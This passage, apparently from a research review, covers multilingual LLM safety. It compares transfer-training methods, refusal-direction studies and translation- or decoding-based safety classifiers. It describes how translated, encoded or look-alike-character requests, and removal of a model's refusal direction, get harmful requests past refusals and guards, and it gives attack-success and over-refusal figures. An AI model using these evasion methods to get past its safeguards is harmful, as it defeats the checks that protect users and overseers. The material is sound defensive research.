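| Bengali | yes | 14.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Italian | no | 22.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese | no | 13.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | no | 17.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Thai | no | 10.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | no | 69.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
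| Javanese | no | 39.4 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| All ten languages | | 21.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 21.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

In Llama 3, on-policy training lowered the average rate for the six unseen languages from 28.9% to 2.5%, within a point of the result for Arabic and Bengali. Qwen3 also improved in all six languages, but only slightly in Javanese, and its Swahili rate stayed high. After off-policy training, its Swahili rate was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe ones. The model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write usable Swahili, which protects against misuse but doesn't help Swahili speakers with ordinary questions.

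The Javanese result is harder to explain, because invalid answers were rare outside Swahili. Qwen3's rate in Javanese barely changed on MultiJail but fell from 18.0% to 3.2% on requests from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Transfer to an unseen language can evidently depend on the kind of request.

MSD did little harm to general ability. On-policy training left Llama 3's score on a multilingual version of MMLU unchanged at 48.2% and raised its score on translated arithmetic problems from 56.0% to 58.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on written refusals cut the same scores to 17.7% and 20.8%. But neither test would reveal the kind of over-refusal that Olmo developed after training on MSafeTemp. This may also be a risk with MSD, because its training set consisted of harmful requests.

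Qin and colleagues estimate that generating answers costs $450 to $1,200 for the competing training methods and nothing for MSD. The saving is trivial at this scale but would grow with the number of languages and requests. MSD still needs accurate translations of the requests, and it can't supply safeguards that the model lacks in the source language. The source language doesn't have to be English. Qwen3's on-policy rate was 11.8% with Chinese as the source, compared with 10.0% with English.

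### Matching preferences, representations and layers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, compared how strongly a model prefers safe answers in each language. Their reward gap is the average log-probability per token of a safe answer minus that of an unsafe answer to the same request. In Llama 3.1 the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and attack success was 9% and 57%. Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) trains the model to minimize

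(*β* × gap in the target language − gap in English)²

where *β* is a scaling constant and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. Another term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to where they were. DPO pushes safe and unsafe answers apart without a set target, so errors in translated answers can mislead it, whereas MPO aims for the gap the model already has in English. On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama 3.1's average attack success from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO.

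MPO still needs answers in each language. Zhao and colleagues machine-translated 100 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, into every target language, so Lemofouet and colleagues are wrong to say the method does without such pairs. Other teams have also reported weaker results than MPO's inventors did. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, MPO lowered Llama 3's average only from 21.2% to 11.8% and made Bengali worse, raising it from 14.0% to 22.2%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested MPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where unsafe answers fell in seven languages but rose in Hebrew from 109 to 135 out of 313. Both teams were promoting rival methods and may have tuned MPO less carefully than its inventors did.

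Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need safety answers in only one language. While the model trains on those, it also reads each prompt in several languages, and an added multilingual consistency loss pulls its internal representations of the versions together. For each version, a small trainable layer turns the model's state at the last token of the prompt into a vector of length 1. The vectors for *m* languages form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values *σ*₁ to *σ*ₘ, from largest to smallest, show how far the columns share a direction. With ten languages, ten identical vectors give *σ*₁ = √10 and zeros for the rest, while ten mutually perpendicular vectors give ten values of 1. The loss

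−log [exp(*σ*₁/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*σ*ⱼ/*τ*)]

is small when *σ*₁ dominates, with the constant *τ* controlling how sharply. Bu and colleagues report that it brought safety in the other languages to a level comparable with English, with limited effect on general ability. They tested five high-resource and five low-resource languages, including Pashto and Kurdish.

Layer swapping merges two fine-tuned models without further training. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples in a language such as Korean. They measured how far each part of each layer had moved from the original model in each copy. For the merged model, they took each part from the copy where it accounted for a clearly larger share of that copy's movement, and averaged the two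 versions when the shares were close.

Across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the merged Llama 3.1 models gave unsafe answers to 31.4% of MultiJail prompts, compared with 53.9% for the language copies. The English safety copy had the lowest rate, 24.2%, compared with 46.0% for the original model. English safety training alone therefore transferred to all four languages, and merging lost some of that safety to keep the language training. In Qwen3, English safety training made almost no difference (41.3% against 41.4%), and the merged models were only slightly better, at 39.4%. These rates depend heavily on which model judges the answers. The original Llama's unsafe rate in Swahili was 55.9% according to Google's Gemma 3 and 14.7% according to Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier.

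*One Anchor for All* (2026) also relies on English safety data, but it identifies a small set of neurons linked to safety across both languages and modalities and updates only those.

### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

All these methods assume that a request in another language can reach whatever makes the model refuse in English. The best evidence for this comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They averaged a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, over harmful prompts and again over harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a refusal direction. If *r* is that direction scaled to length 1 and *x* is an activation, the operation

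*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

removes the part of *x* that lies along it. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in all the safety-aligned languages tested, meaning those in which they normally refuse. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90%.

Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2's activations, which should make the model refuse, cut compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English, which they consider a key reason translated attacks work even where the refusal direction is shared.

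Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of it lay along the English refusal direction. If *e* is the English difference and *d* the difference in the other language, the retained share is

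(*d* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in a language push the model towards refusal as strongly as English ones do. For literal translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localized prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main problem. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so failure to understand the language was not always the cause either.

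The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models of seven or eight billion parameters, but English was the only language they had in common, and the results for Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study, were much as Oppong and colleagues would predict. The studies also measured different things. Removing a direction shows that refusals depend on it when they happen, while the retained share shows how far a harmful prompt activates it. A model could therefore have one refusal mechanism for every language and still fail to activate it in Hausa.

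Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found signs of this when she repeated the 2025 experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The refusal mechanism could therefore work in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in those languages seldom activated it by themselves.

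Transfer the other way was weaker. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 5% to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't work reliably in any language. Her Tajik results are less clear-cut, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

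She also found that the Bashkir refusal signal most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, although she had extracted the English direction at layer 30. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from a single layer, so they may have missed some signal in other layers. Their measurements are also correlational. They note that models break Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort the results.

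Swahili offers a rough check on whether these internal measurements predict how well a repair will work. Oppong and colleagues found a substantial link between Swahili and English refusal in Llama and none in Qwen2.5. MSD nearly eliminated Swahili failures in Llama 3 but not in Qwen3. Layer swapping cut unsafe Swahili answers in Llama 3.1 from 58.5% in the language copy to 44.3%, but left Qwen3 at about 73%. The studies used different versions of both models, so the agreement between them is only suggestive, but a developer could measure the link with little effort before choosing between transfer and new data.

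Knowing the shared direction has not been enough to produce a good defence. When Qin and colleagues tested a method based on the 2025 findings, average attack success on MultiJail rose slightly, from 21.2% to 22.4% for Llama 3 and from 21.7% to 23.5% for Qwen3.

### Does reasoning improve transfer?

A model that reasons about a request before answering might recognize harm in any language. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching o-series models the text of the company's safety policies and training them to reason about the relevant passages before answering. In an early test of transfer, OpenAI limited the safety data to English prompts in plain text, tried the model on jailbreaks in other languages and encodings, and reported strong generalization. A test would have to compare training with and without the reasoning to show that the reasoning was responsible.

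Qin and colleagues came closer to that in 2026 by varying what the MSD teacher received. When the teacher received the English request without an instruction to reason in English, on-policy training left Llama 3's attack success at 7.0%. Adding the instruction lowered it to 2.0%. Part of that gain may have come from more stable training, because Llama's arithmetic score fell to 16.0% without the instruction, compared with 58.1% with it. Qwen3 gives cleaner evidence, because its arithmetic score was about 74% either way and the instruction still cut attack success from 15.6% to 10.0%.

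English may not be the best language for the reasoning. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project in January 2026, Al Sahili fine-tuned a reasoning model on safety examples and found that translating the written-out reasoning worked better than English-only training, often even on English tests. This is compatible with the MSD result, which compared reasoning in English with no instruction to reason, not with reasoning in the user's language. But someone has to produce and check the translated reasoning in every language, which is some of the work that transfer is meant to avoid.

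## Does translating inputs into English before classifying them work?

A developer can also translate users' messages into English and check them with an English safety classifier, without changing the main model. This method, called translate-then-classify, works well for detecting toxic comments in most languages with plenty of text. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025) found that it beat classifiers with no training on the target data in 13 of 16 languages. The benefit was smaller in languages with little text, where safety gaps tend to be widest. There is less evidence on harmful requests to chatbots, and the results are mixed.

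### How the method works

Suppose a user writes in Thai. Software identifies the language and sends the message to a translator, which may be a conventional translation system or a large language model. An English classifier scores the translation, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. The main model can still receive the original Thai, so a translation error affects the check but not the answer. The same steps can also screen the model's answer.

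Developers can instead translate labelled English examples into many languages and use them to train a classifier that reads Thai directly, as *CREST* (2025) does. The examples need translating only once, whereas translate-then-classify must translate every message. But translate-then-classify needs no labelled Thai data, and a better translator or English classifier improves it without retraining.

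### The evidence on toxic comments

Bell and colleagues, a team led from Meta, tested 27 pipelines in 17 languages. Each pipeline was a classifier with or without a translator. The ten datasets contained human-written comments and posts labelled by human annotators. The translators were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and NLLB-200, Meta's conventional translation model for 200 languages. Eight of the nine classifiers were small models trained to detect toxicity, and the ninth was Llama used as a judge.

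They scored most pipelines by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC is the probability that a pipeline scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it also doesn't show how many comments a finished filter would miss or wrongly block.

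The table shows the best AUC of each kind for every language. The languages are ordered by their number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. "Other data" means the direct classifier was trained on a different source from the test, and "matching data" means it was trained on the same source.

| Language | Documents (millions) | Direct, other data | Translated | Direct, matching data |
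|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
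| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In three of seven languages (German, Turkish and Amharic), translation outperformed classifiers trained on matching data. A developer who has good labelled data in a language therefore has less reason to translate, but few languages have such data.

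Four of translation's 13 wins over the other classifiers mean little, because in those languages (Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada) both approaches scored below 0.5, ranking comments worse than guessing would. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation didn't win. In the ten languages where at least one approach beat guessing, translation won in nine, losing only in Levantine Arabic. The five Indian languages all came from one dataset, so faulty labels or an unusual style of comment may explain their scores.

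The comparison is also slightly biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best pipeline of each kind after seeing the test results, and there were more combinations with translation to pick from. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation and chose only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Bell and colleagues then held the classifiers constant and compared languages to see what drives the benefit. The gain from translation was larger in languages with more web text, whichever of four translators they used, and it rose with measured translation quality. Both relationships were stronger for NLLB-200 than for the language models. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could therefore widen the performance gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Amharic, which has the least text but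 the highest score, is an odd exception. A near-perfect result from a small Llama model translating Amharic needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, translating first improved accuracy in six of the seven low-resource languages. A small English toxicity classifier also beat the judge in six of the seven. These results show that this judge was weak in low-resource languages, but they don't show that translation helps those languages most. They also may not hold for the much stronger models available now.

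### When translation beats direct classification

An illustrative example with invented figures shows how the two stages combine. Suppose translation preserves the harmful meaning of 90% of harmful messages, and the English classifier catches 95% of those. Recall is then

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

Out of 1,000 harmful messages, translation loses 100, the classifier misses another 45, and the system catches 855. A classifier that reads the original language does better only if its own recall is above 85.5%. More generally, translation gives higher recall when

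share of meanings preserved > direct recall / English recall

Translation must preserve at least 84.2% of harmful meanings to match a direct classifier that catches 80%, and at least 94.7% to match one that catches 90%.

| Harmful meanings preserved (invented) | Recall after translation | Compared with direct recall of 80% | Compared with direct recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93.1% | 13.1 points better | 3.1 points better |
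| 90% | 85.5% | 5.5 points better | 4.5 points worse |
| 80% | 76.0% | 4.0 points worse | 14.0 points worse |
| 60% | 57.0% | 23.0 points worse | 33.0 points worse |

Translating first can still work better than classifying the original text when the translation is poor, because direct classifiers also get worse in languages with little text. For example, if a direct classifier catches only 50% of harmful inputs in a language, a translator that preserves the harmful meaning of 60% is still the better choice.

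The formula assumes that the classifier never flags a message whose meaning the translator has lost. In practice it may flag some, because a garbled request can still contain a word such as "explosive". If the classifier flagged 20% of the garbled messages, recall in the first example would rise to 87.5%. A fair comparison must also hold the false-positive rate equal, since either method can catch more harmful messages by flagging more messages overall.

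### Translators that refuse

Safety-trained language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful messages, which is why Paul and colleagues used a conventional translator for unsafe training data. Refusals do more damage in a screening system, because the English classifier may receive the refusal instead of a translation, label it harmless and let the original request through to the main model.

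Refusals are also hard to predict. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations of ordinary benchmark sentences (0.55%), and that PaLM-2, an older Google model, returned nothing for 23. One system translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked the Czech translation.

Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translation examples, which reduced its refusals to translate in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the original model's apparent refusals in five languages and found that the fine-tuned model had translated every item in the sample. AUC improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource languages, but fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy in low-resource ones.

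A developer could also treat a refusal as a warning and send the message to a conventional translator or a human reviewer. That requires software that recognizes refusals, and the detector Bell and colleagues used made mistakes. The annotators confirmed all the detected refusals they checked in Thai and German, but only 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. Checking that a translation exists and has the right format also misses some failures. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a pipeline whose output passed structural checks for 99.94% of two datasets, but a separate quality check found failed translations.

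### What translation loses or adds

Slurs and taboo expressions often have no direct English equivalent, so a translation may lose their force. Even when the translation is correct, an English classifier may lack the local knowledge it needs, as with the Filipino question about educating the Badjao.

Translators can add toxicity too, which leads to false alarms. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the study that introduced NLLB-200, translated nearly harmless text into English from 201 languages. A word-list detector found possible added toxicity in 555 sentences, across 200 of the 201 languages. That is a low rate for so many translations, and the detector may have flagged some of the 555 by mistake.

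The choice of translator can change how a model labels a post. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had language models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then label English translations of the same posts. On a sample of 125 posts, three leading models changed 12.0% to 15.2% of their labels with Google's translations and 19.2% to 24.8% with translations from a small version of NLLB-200. The labels for the two translations matched only 77% to 86% of the time.

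*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found similar variation when GPT-4o judged chatbot answers. In lower-resource languages, its verdicts on the original answers and on NLLB translations agreed in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases. With a second translation from Microsoft's Azure service, all three verdicts agreed in 60.3% to 85.5% of cases in Igbo and Swahili. Agreement doesn't show which verdict was right, but an answer is a poor candidate for automatic blocking if its two translations get opposite verdicts.

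Many people mix languages within a sentence or write their own language in Latin letters. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists such mixed text, along with dialect, among the inputs whose meaning translation is most likely to distort. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether translation helps. One found it ineffective for mixed text, and another found it better than prompting in the original language for three South Asian languages.

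In one experiment, perfectly translating mixed Tamil-English posts into English would have saved human reviewers' time and reduced false flags, but let slightly more hate through. For *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) rewrote 3,017 English test posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, so the originals serve as perfect translations. They ran both versions through a hate-speech detector that could allow a post, flag it or send it to a human. The decision changed for 26.5% of posts. The detector sent 29.7% of the mixed posts to humans, compared with 13.8% of the English ones, and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless mixed posts, compared with 6.9% in English. However, it allowed only 1.1% of the hateful mixed posts, compared with 4.0% of the hateful English ones.

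They also tried sending a post to a human whenever the detector classified its two versions differently. This reduced errors in automatic decisions but gave reviewers more work. A developer could use translation in the same way, by classifying both the original input and its English translation and sending the input to a human when the results differ.

### What it costs

Translation adds a delay to every message that needs it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a jailbreak detector with a translation layer, reports a delay of at most 56 milliseconds in tests covering English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, which a chatbot user would not notice. That figure may not hold for longer inputs. A translator has to write out the whole message, whereas a classifier may need to produce only a label, so a long document takes much longer to translate than a short question. *Sentra-Guard* also reports near-perfect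 detection scores, so other developers are unlikely to match them.

Translating more text costs more, because commercial services usually charge by the character and a developer's own translator needs computing power. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues list delay, computation and new kinds of failure as drawbacks of translation, but they did not measure them. If a system skips translation for English messages, the extra delay and translation errors affect only people who write in other languages.

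### Does the result extend to harmful requests?

Evidence from toxicity classification applies only in part to harmful requests. A toxicity classifier detects insulting or hateful language, but a request for a poison recipe can be perfectly polite. Names of chemicals and weapons often have exact English equivalents, which should make some requests easier to translate than insults. Other requests depend on a single phrase. Zhang and colleagues found that a "hot-wire a car" prompt had lost its harmful meaning in translation.

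*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) is the most direct test on harmful chatbot content. It combined a translator with a three-billion-parameter English classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translators had been trained on little harmful text, so they fine-tuned theirs on a million translated examples and extended it from about 50 languages to 132. They then translated 500 English answers from a model without safety training into the other languages and ran them through the system. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. They traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures.

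They also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B classifier on the original text in seven languages. The table gives the accuracy of both systems.

| Language | X-Guard, translates first | Llama Guard 3 8B, reads the original |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
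| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |

X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard in four of the seven languages, but its English classifier was better to begin with. Relative to each model's own English score, X-Guard lost more accuracy than Llama Guard in every language except Hindi and Thai. Its worst results were in French, Spanish and Italian, even though plenty of text exists in those languages, so a weak translator can cancel that advantage. The test may also overstate X-Guard's accuracy, because text translated from English is probably easier to translate back than text that a native speaker wrote.

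X-Guard correctly classified 83% of 100 prompts that hid a harmful question between harmless ones in other languages, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. X-Guard translated each question separately, but this approach can't separate languages mixed within one sentence.

The 2026 evidence is mostly indirect, but *Going PLACES* (2026) tested translation before a modern safety classifier, using prompts from contests to find harmful outputs from image generators. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, labeled more than 90% of the prompts safe both before and after Google Translate converted their non-English parts into English. Translation helped with only another 2.13%, which ShieldGemma had labeled safe in mixed-language form but flagged in English.

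For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) produced safe and unsafe English prompts about local situations, translated them into ten African languages and had native speakers correct the translations. The English versions are roughly what a perfect translator would produce, so a classifier's score on them estimates the most that translation could achieve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points higher on the English versions, so translation could help it considerably. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to African languages did slightly better on the African-language prompts, so translation would probably make it worse. When models had to choose among ten categories of harm, one of the best, Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages, so even perfect translation would have added only about 3 points.

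For guards that check an AI agent's actions, translating inputs into English could mainly help smaller models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request into other languages and left the rest of the agent's record unchanged. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, an average of 1.5% of verdicts changed in French and 4.4% in Amharic, beyond each guard's normal variation. For leading models, the change was about one percentage point at most, so translating inputs into English could improve their verdicts very little.

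Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests into English before they reach the guard, as an untested fix for guards that block too many harmless actions. Two of their findings suggest it could work. Rewording the requests in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by no more than 1.4 points beyond normal variation, so a translation that changes the wording but keeps the meaning should have little effect on them. Some guards also seemed to react to a mismatch between a foreign-language request and the agent's English notes about it, and translating the request would remove that mismatch.

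## Can encoded or disguised text be decoded before it is checked?

Before a safety classifier checks a message, software can reliably undo many disguises, including look-alike letters, invisible characters and standard encodings such as Base64, but it can undo only those its developers anticipated. Asking a language model to restate the request in plain English covers more disguises but is less reliable. In a 2026 test of that method, no setup cut attack success to 40% or less without refusing at least 70% of the harmless test prompts.

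### Why a classifier misses text that the main model can read

A safety classifier learns mostly from labelled examples in plain language, so it can miss a request written in an encoding or program code that the main model learned to read in pretraining. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, links this to mismatched generalization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, call the result the decode gap. When they placed harmful requests inside program code without changing the wording, classifiers blocked 43.4% of them, down from 97.4%.

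The table shows "Hello world" in six disguises, with the step that undoes each.

| Disguise | What arrives | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters, designed for East Asian text | Ｈｅｌｌｏ ｗｏｒｌｄ | Unicode normalization |
| Cyrillic о in place of Latin o | Hellо wоrld | Look-alike mapping |
| Invisible characters between the letters | Hello world | Removal of invisible characters |
| Base64 | SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ= | Base64 decoding |
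| Hexadecimal, with two digits per letter | 48656c6c6f20776f726c64 | Hexadecimal decoding |
| Hexadecimal, then Base64 | NDg2NTZjNmM2ZjIwNzc2ZjcyNmM2NA== | Base64 decoding, then hexadecimal decoding |

### Restoring the characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows more than one way to encode the same text. For example, Ç can be a single character or a C followed by a cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normalization forms. NFC combines letters with their accents and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace variants such as ligatures, superscripts and full-width letters with plain characters. NFKC therefore converts full-width "Hello world" to plain letters, while NFC leaves it unchanged.

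None of the four forms changes the Cyrillic о, because it is a different letter that looks like a Latin one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a table that maps characters to standard look-alikes. To compare two strings, software applies NFD to each, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its look-alike and applies NFD again. If the results match, a reader could confuse the two strings.

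The full table is meant for comparing strings, not for producing readable text. For example, it turns the digit 1 into the letter l, which would garble a price or a chemical formula. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo counted about 6,565 entries, 31 of which conflict with NFKC, so the result can depend on whether the table or NFKC is applied first. A filter can use a much smaller table, such as the 47 pairs in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026).

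Next, the software deletes invisible characters. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that in Java, deleting one hidden character can join the fragments around it into a new one. The code therefore has to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing.

These repairs work well on the disguises they target. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested them on detectors of AI-written text, which are vulnerable to the same tricks. Invisible characters caused one detector to misidentify 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Cleaning brought that rate back to 1.0% and restored 97% of the altered documents exactly. The classifier has to run after cleaning, because a check on the raw text can miss a word that becomes visible only when the characters are back in standard form.

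### Decoding and rescanning

The software then looks for encoded passages. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt classifier, uses pattern matching to find Base64, decodes it and labels the result as decoded text. Recognizing an encoding is harder than reversing it, because any run of ordinary letters and digits could be Base64. For example, every character in the hexadecimal encoding of "Hello world" is also valid in Base64. A filter can try both decoders and keep whichever result is readable text.

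Ordinary code is better at decoding than a small language model. A simple program exactly restored all 120 Base64 strings that Zhang and colleagues checked. When they asked two models of seven and eight billion parameters to restate Base64 requests in plain English, none of the restatements matched the original.

One round of decoding turns the last string in the table into hexadecimal, which the classifier still can't read. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, recommends applying the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and rescanning it after each round. The study's scanner caught look-alike letters and invisible characters without extra help but missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses. The study did not test nested encodings.

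Rescanning needs a depth limit. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter with seven decoders. Applying all seven to every result could produce 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 versions of one message after three layers. A limit of two or three layers keeps the delay manageable, but the developer must decide what to do with text that is still encoded at the limit. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for AI agents, asks the user to approve heavily disguised computer commands, even when no rule covers the disguise.

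Each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless texts and checks four versions of each message. If its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of harmless messages. The real increase would be smaller, because the versions are usually similar.

### Why a fixed list of decoders is incomplete

Someone can invent a new code and explain it to the model in the same message, and no existing decoder will recognize it. A request can also be disguised without an encoding, for example by rewriting it as formal logic, and there is no standard procedure for turning that back into English. Character tables also go out of date as new characters are added. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* added 13,047 characters and four scripts, for a total of 172,848 characters.

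AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advises against trying to decode every input, because encodings can be nested, decoding adds computation, and product codes, technical documents and programs can trigger false alarms. Its approach relies mainly on checking the model's answer instead.

### What normalization does to legitimate text

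Any normalization step that removes a disguise can also remove meaning. NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, also strips accents and collapses spaces. Stripping accents would make the Vietnamese words *ma* (ghost) and *má* (mother) identical, and collapsing spaces would break a Python program, which depends on indentation.

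Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble damages Russian names. Вера (Vera) becomes "Bepa", which is neither Russian nor English. A filter could change only words that mix alphabets, which would leave Вера intact, but it would then miss an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

Invisible characters have legitimate uses too. In Persian, an invisible character distinguishes "a letter" from "names", and the Unicode Consortium gives similar examples in Malayalam and in the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka. The Consortium's rules for identifiers such as usernames allow these characters only where the script may require them, and a text filter could do the same. Deleting the invisible characters in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales also turns them into plain black flags.

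A developer can avoid most of this damage by normalizing a temporary copy for the classifier and sending the original to the main model. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, applies its most aggressive normalization only to temporary copies. But the main model may then receive something the classifier did not. Sending the normalized text to the main model as well removes that risk but changes what some users wrote.

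### Asking a model to decode

A language model can restate disguised requests that no fixed decoder covers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests in eleven disguises. Five disguises were text, including Base64, formal logic and program code. The other six put the request in an image, which the model first transcribed. The main model restated each request in plain English, and a classifier checked the restatement. In a stricter version, the classifier also checked the text before it was restated. An attack counted as successful if any of the eleven disguises worked.

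The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had 89% attack success and 25.8% over-refusal without a classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Attack success, no restatement | Restatement only | Both versions | Over-refusal, no restatement | Restatement only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
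| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

Checking only the restatement made Llama Guard 3 less effective. It blocked 94% of the requests hidden in program code before restatement but only 21% after, because the prose version lost the details the classifier relied on. Checking both the original and the restatement lowered attack success and raised over-refusal for every classifier. Llama Guard 3 had the best trade-off, with attack success falling 17 points and over-refusal rising 6.5 points, but about half the requests still got through in at least one disguise.

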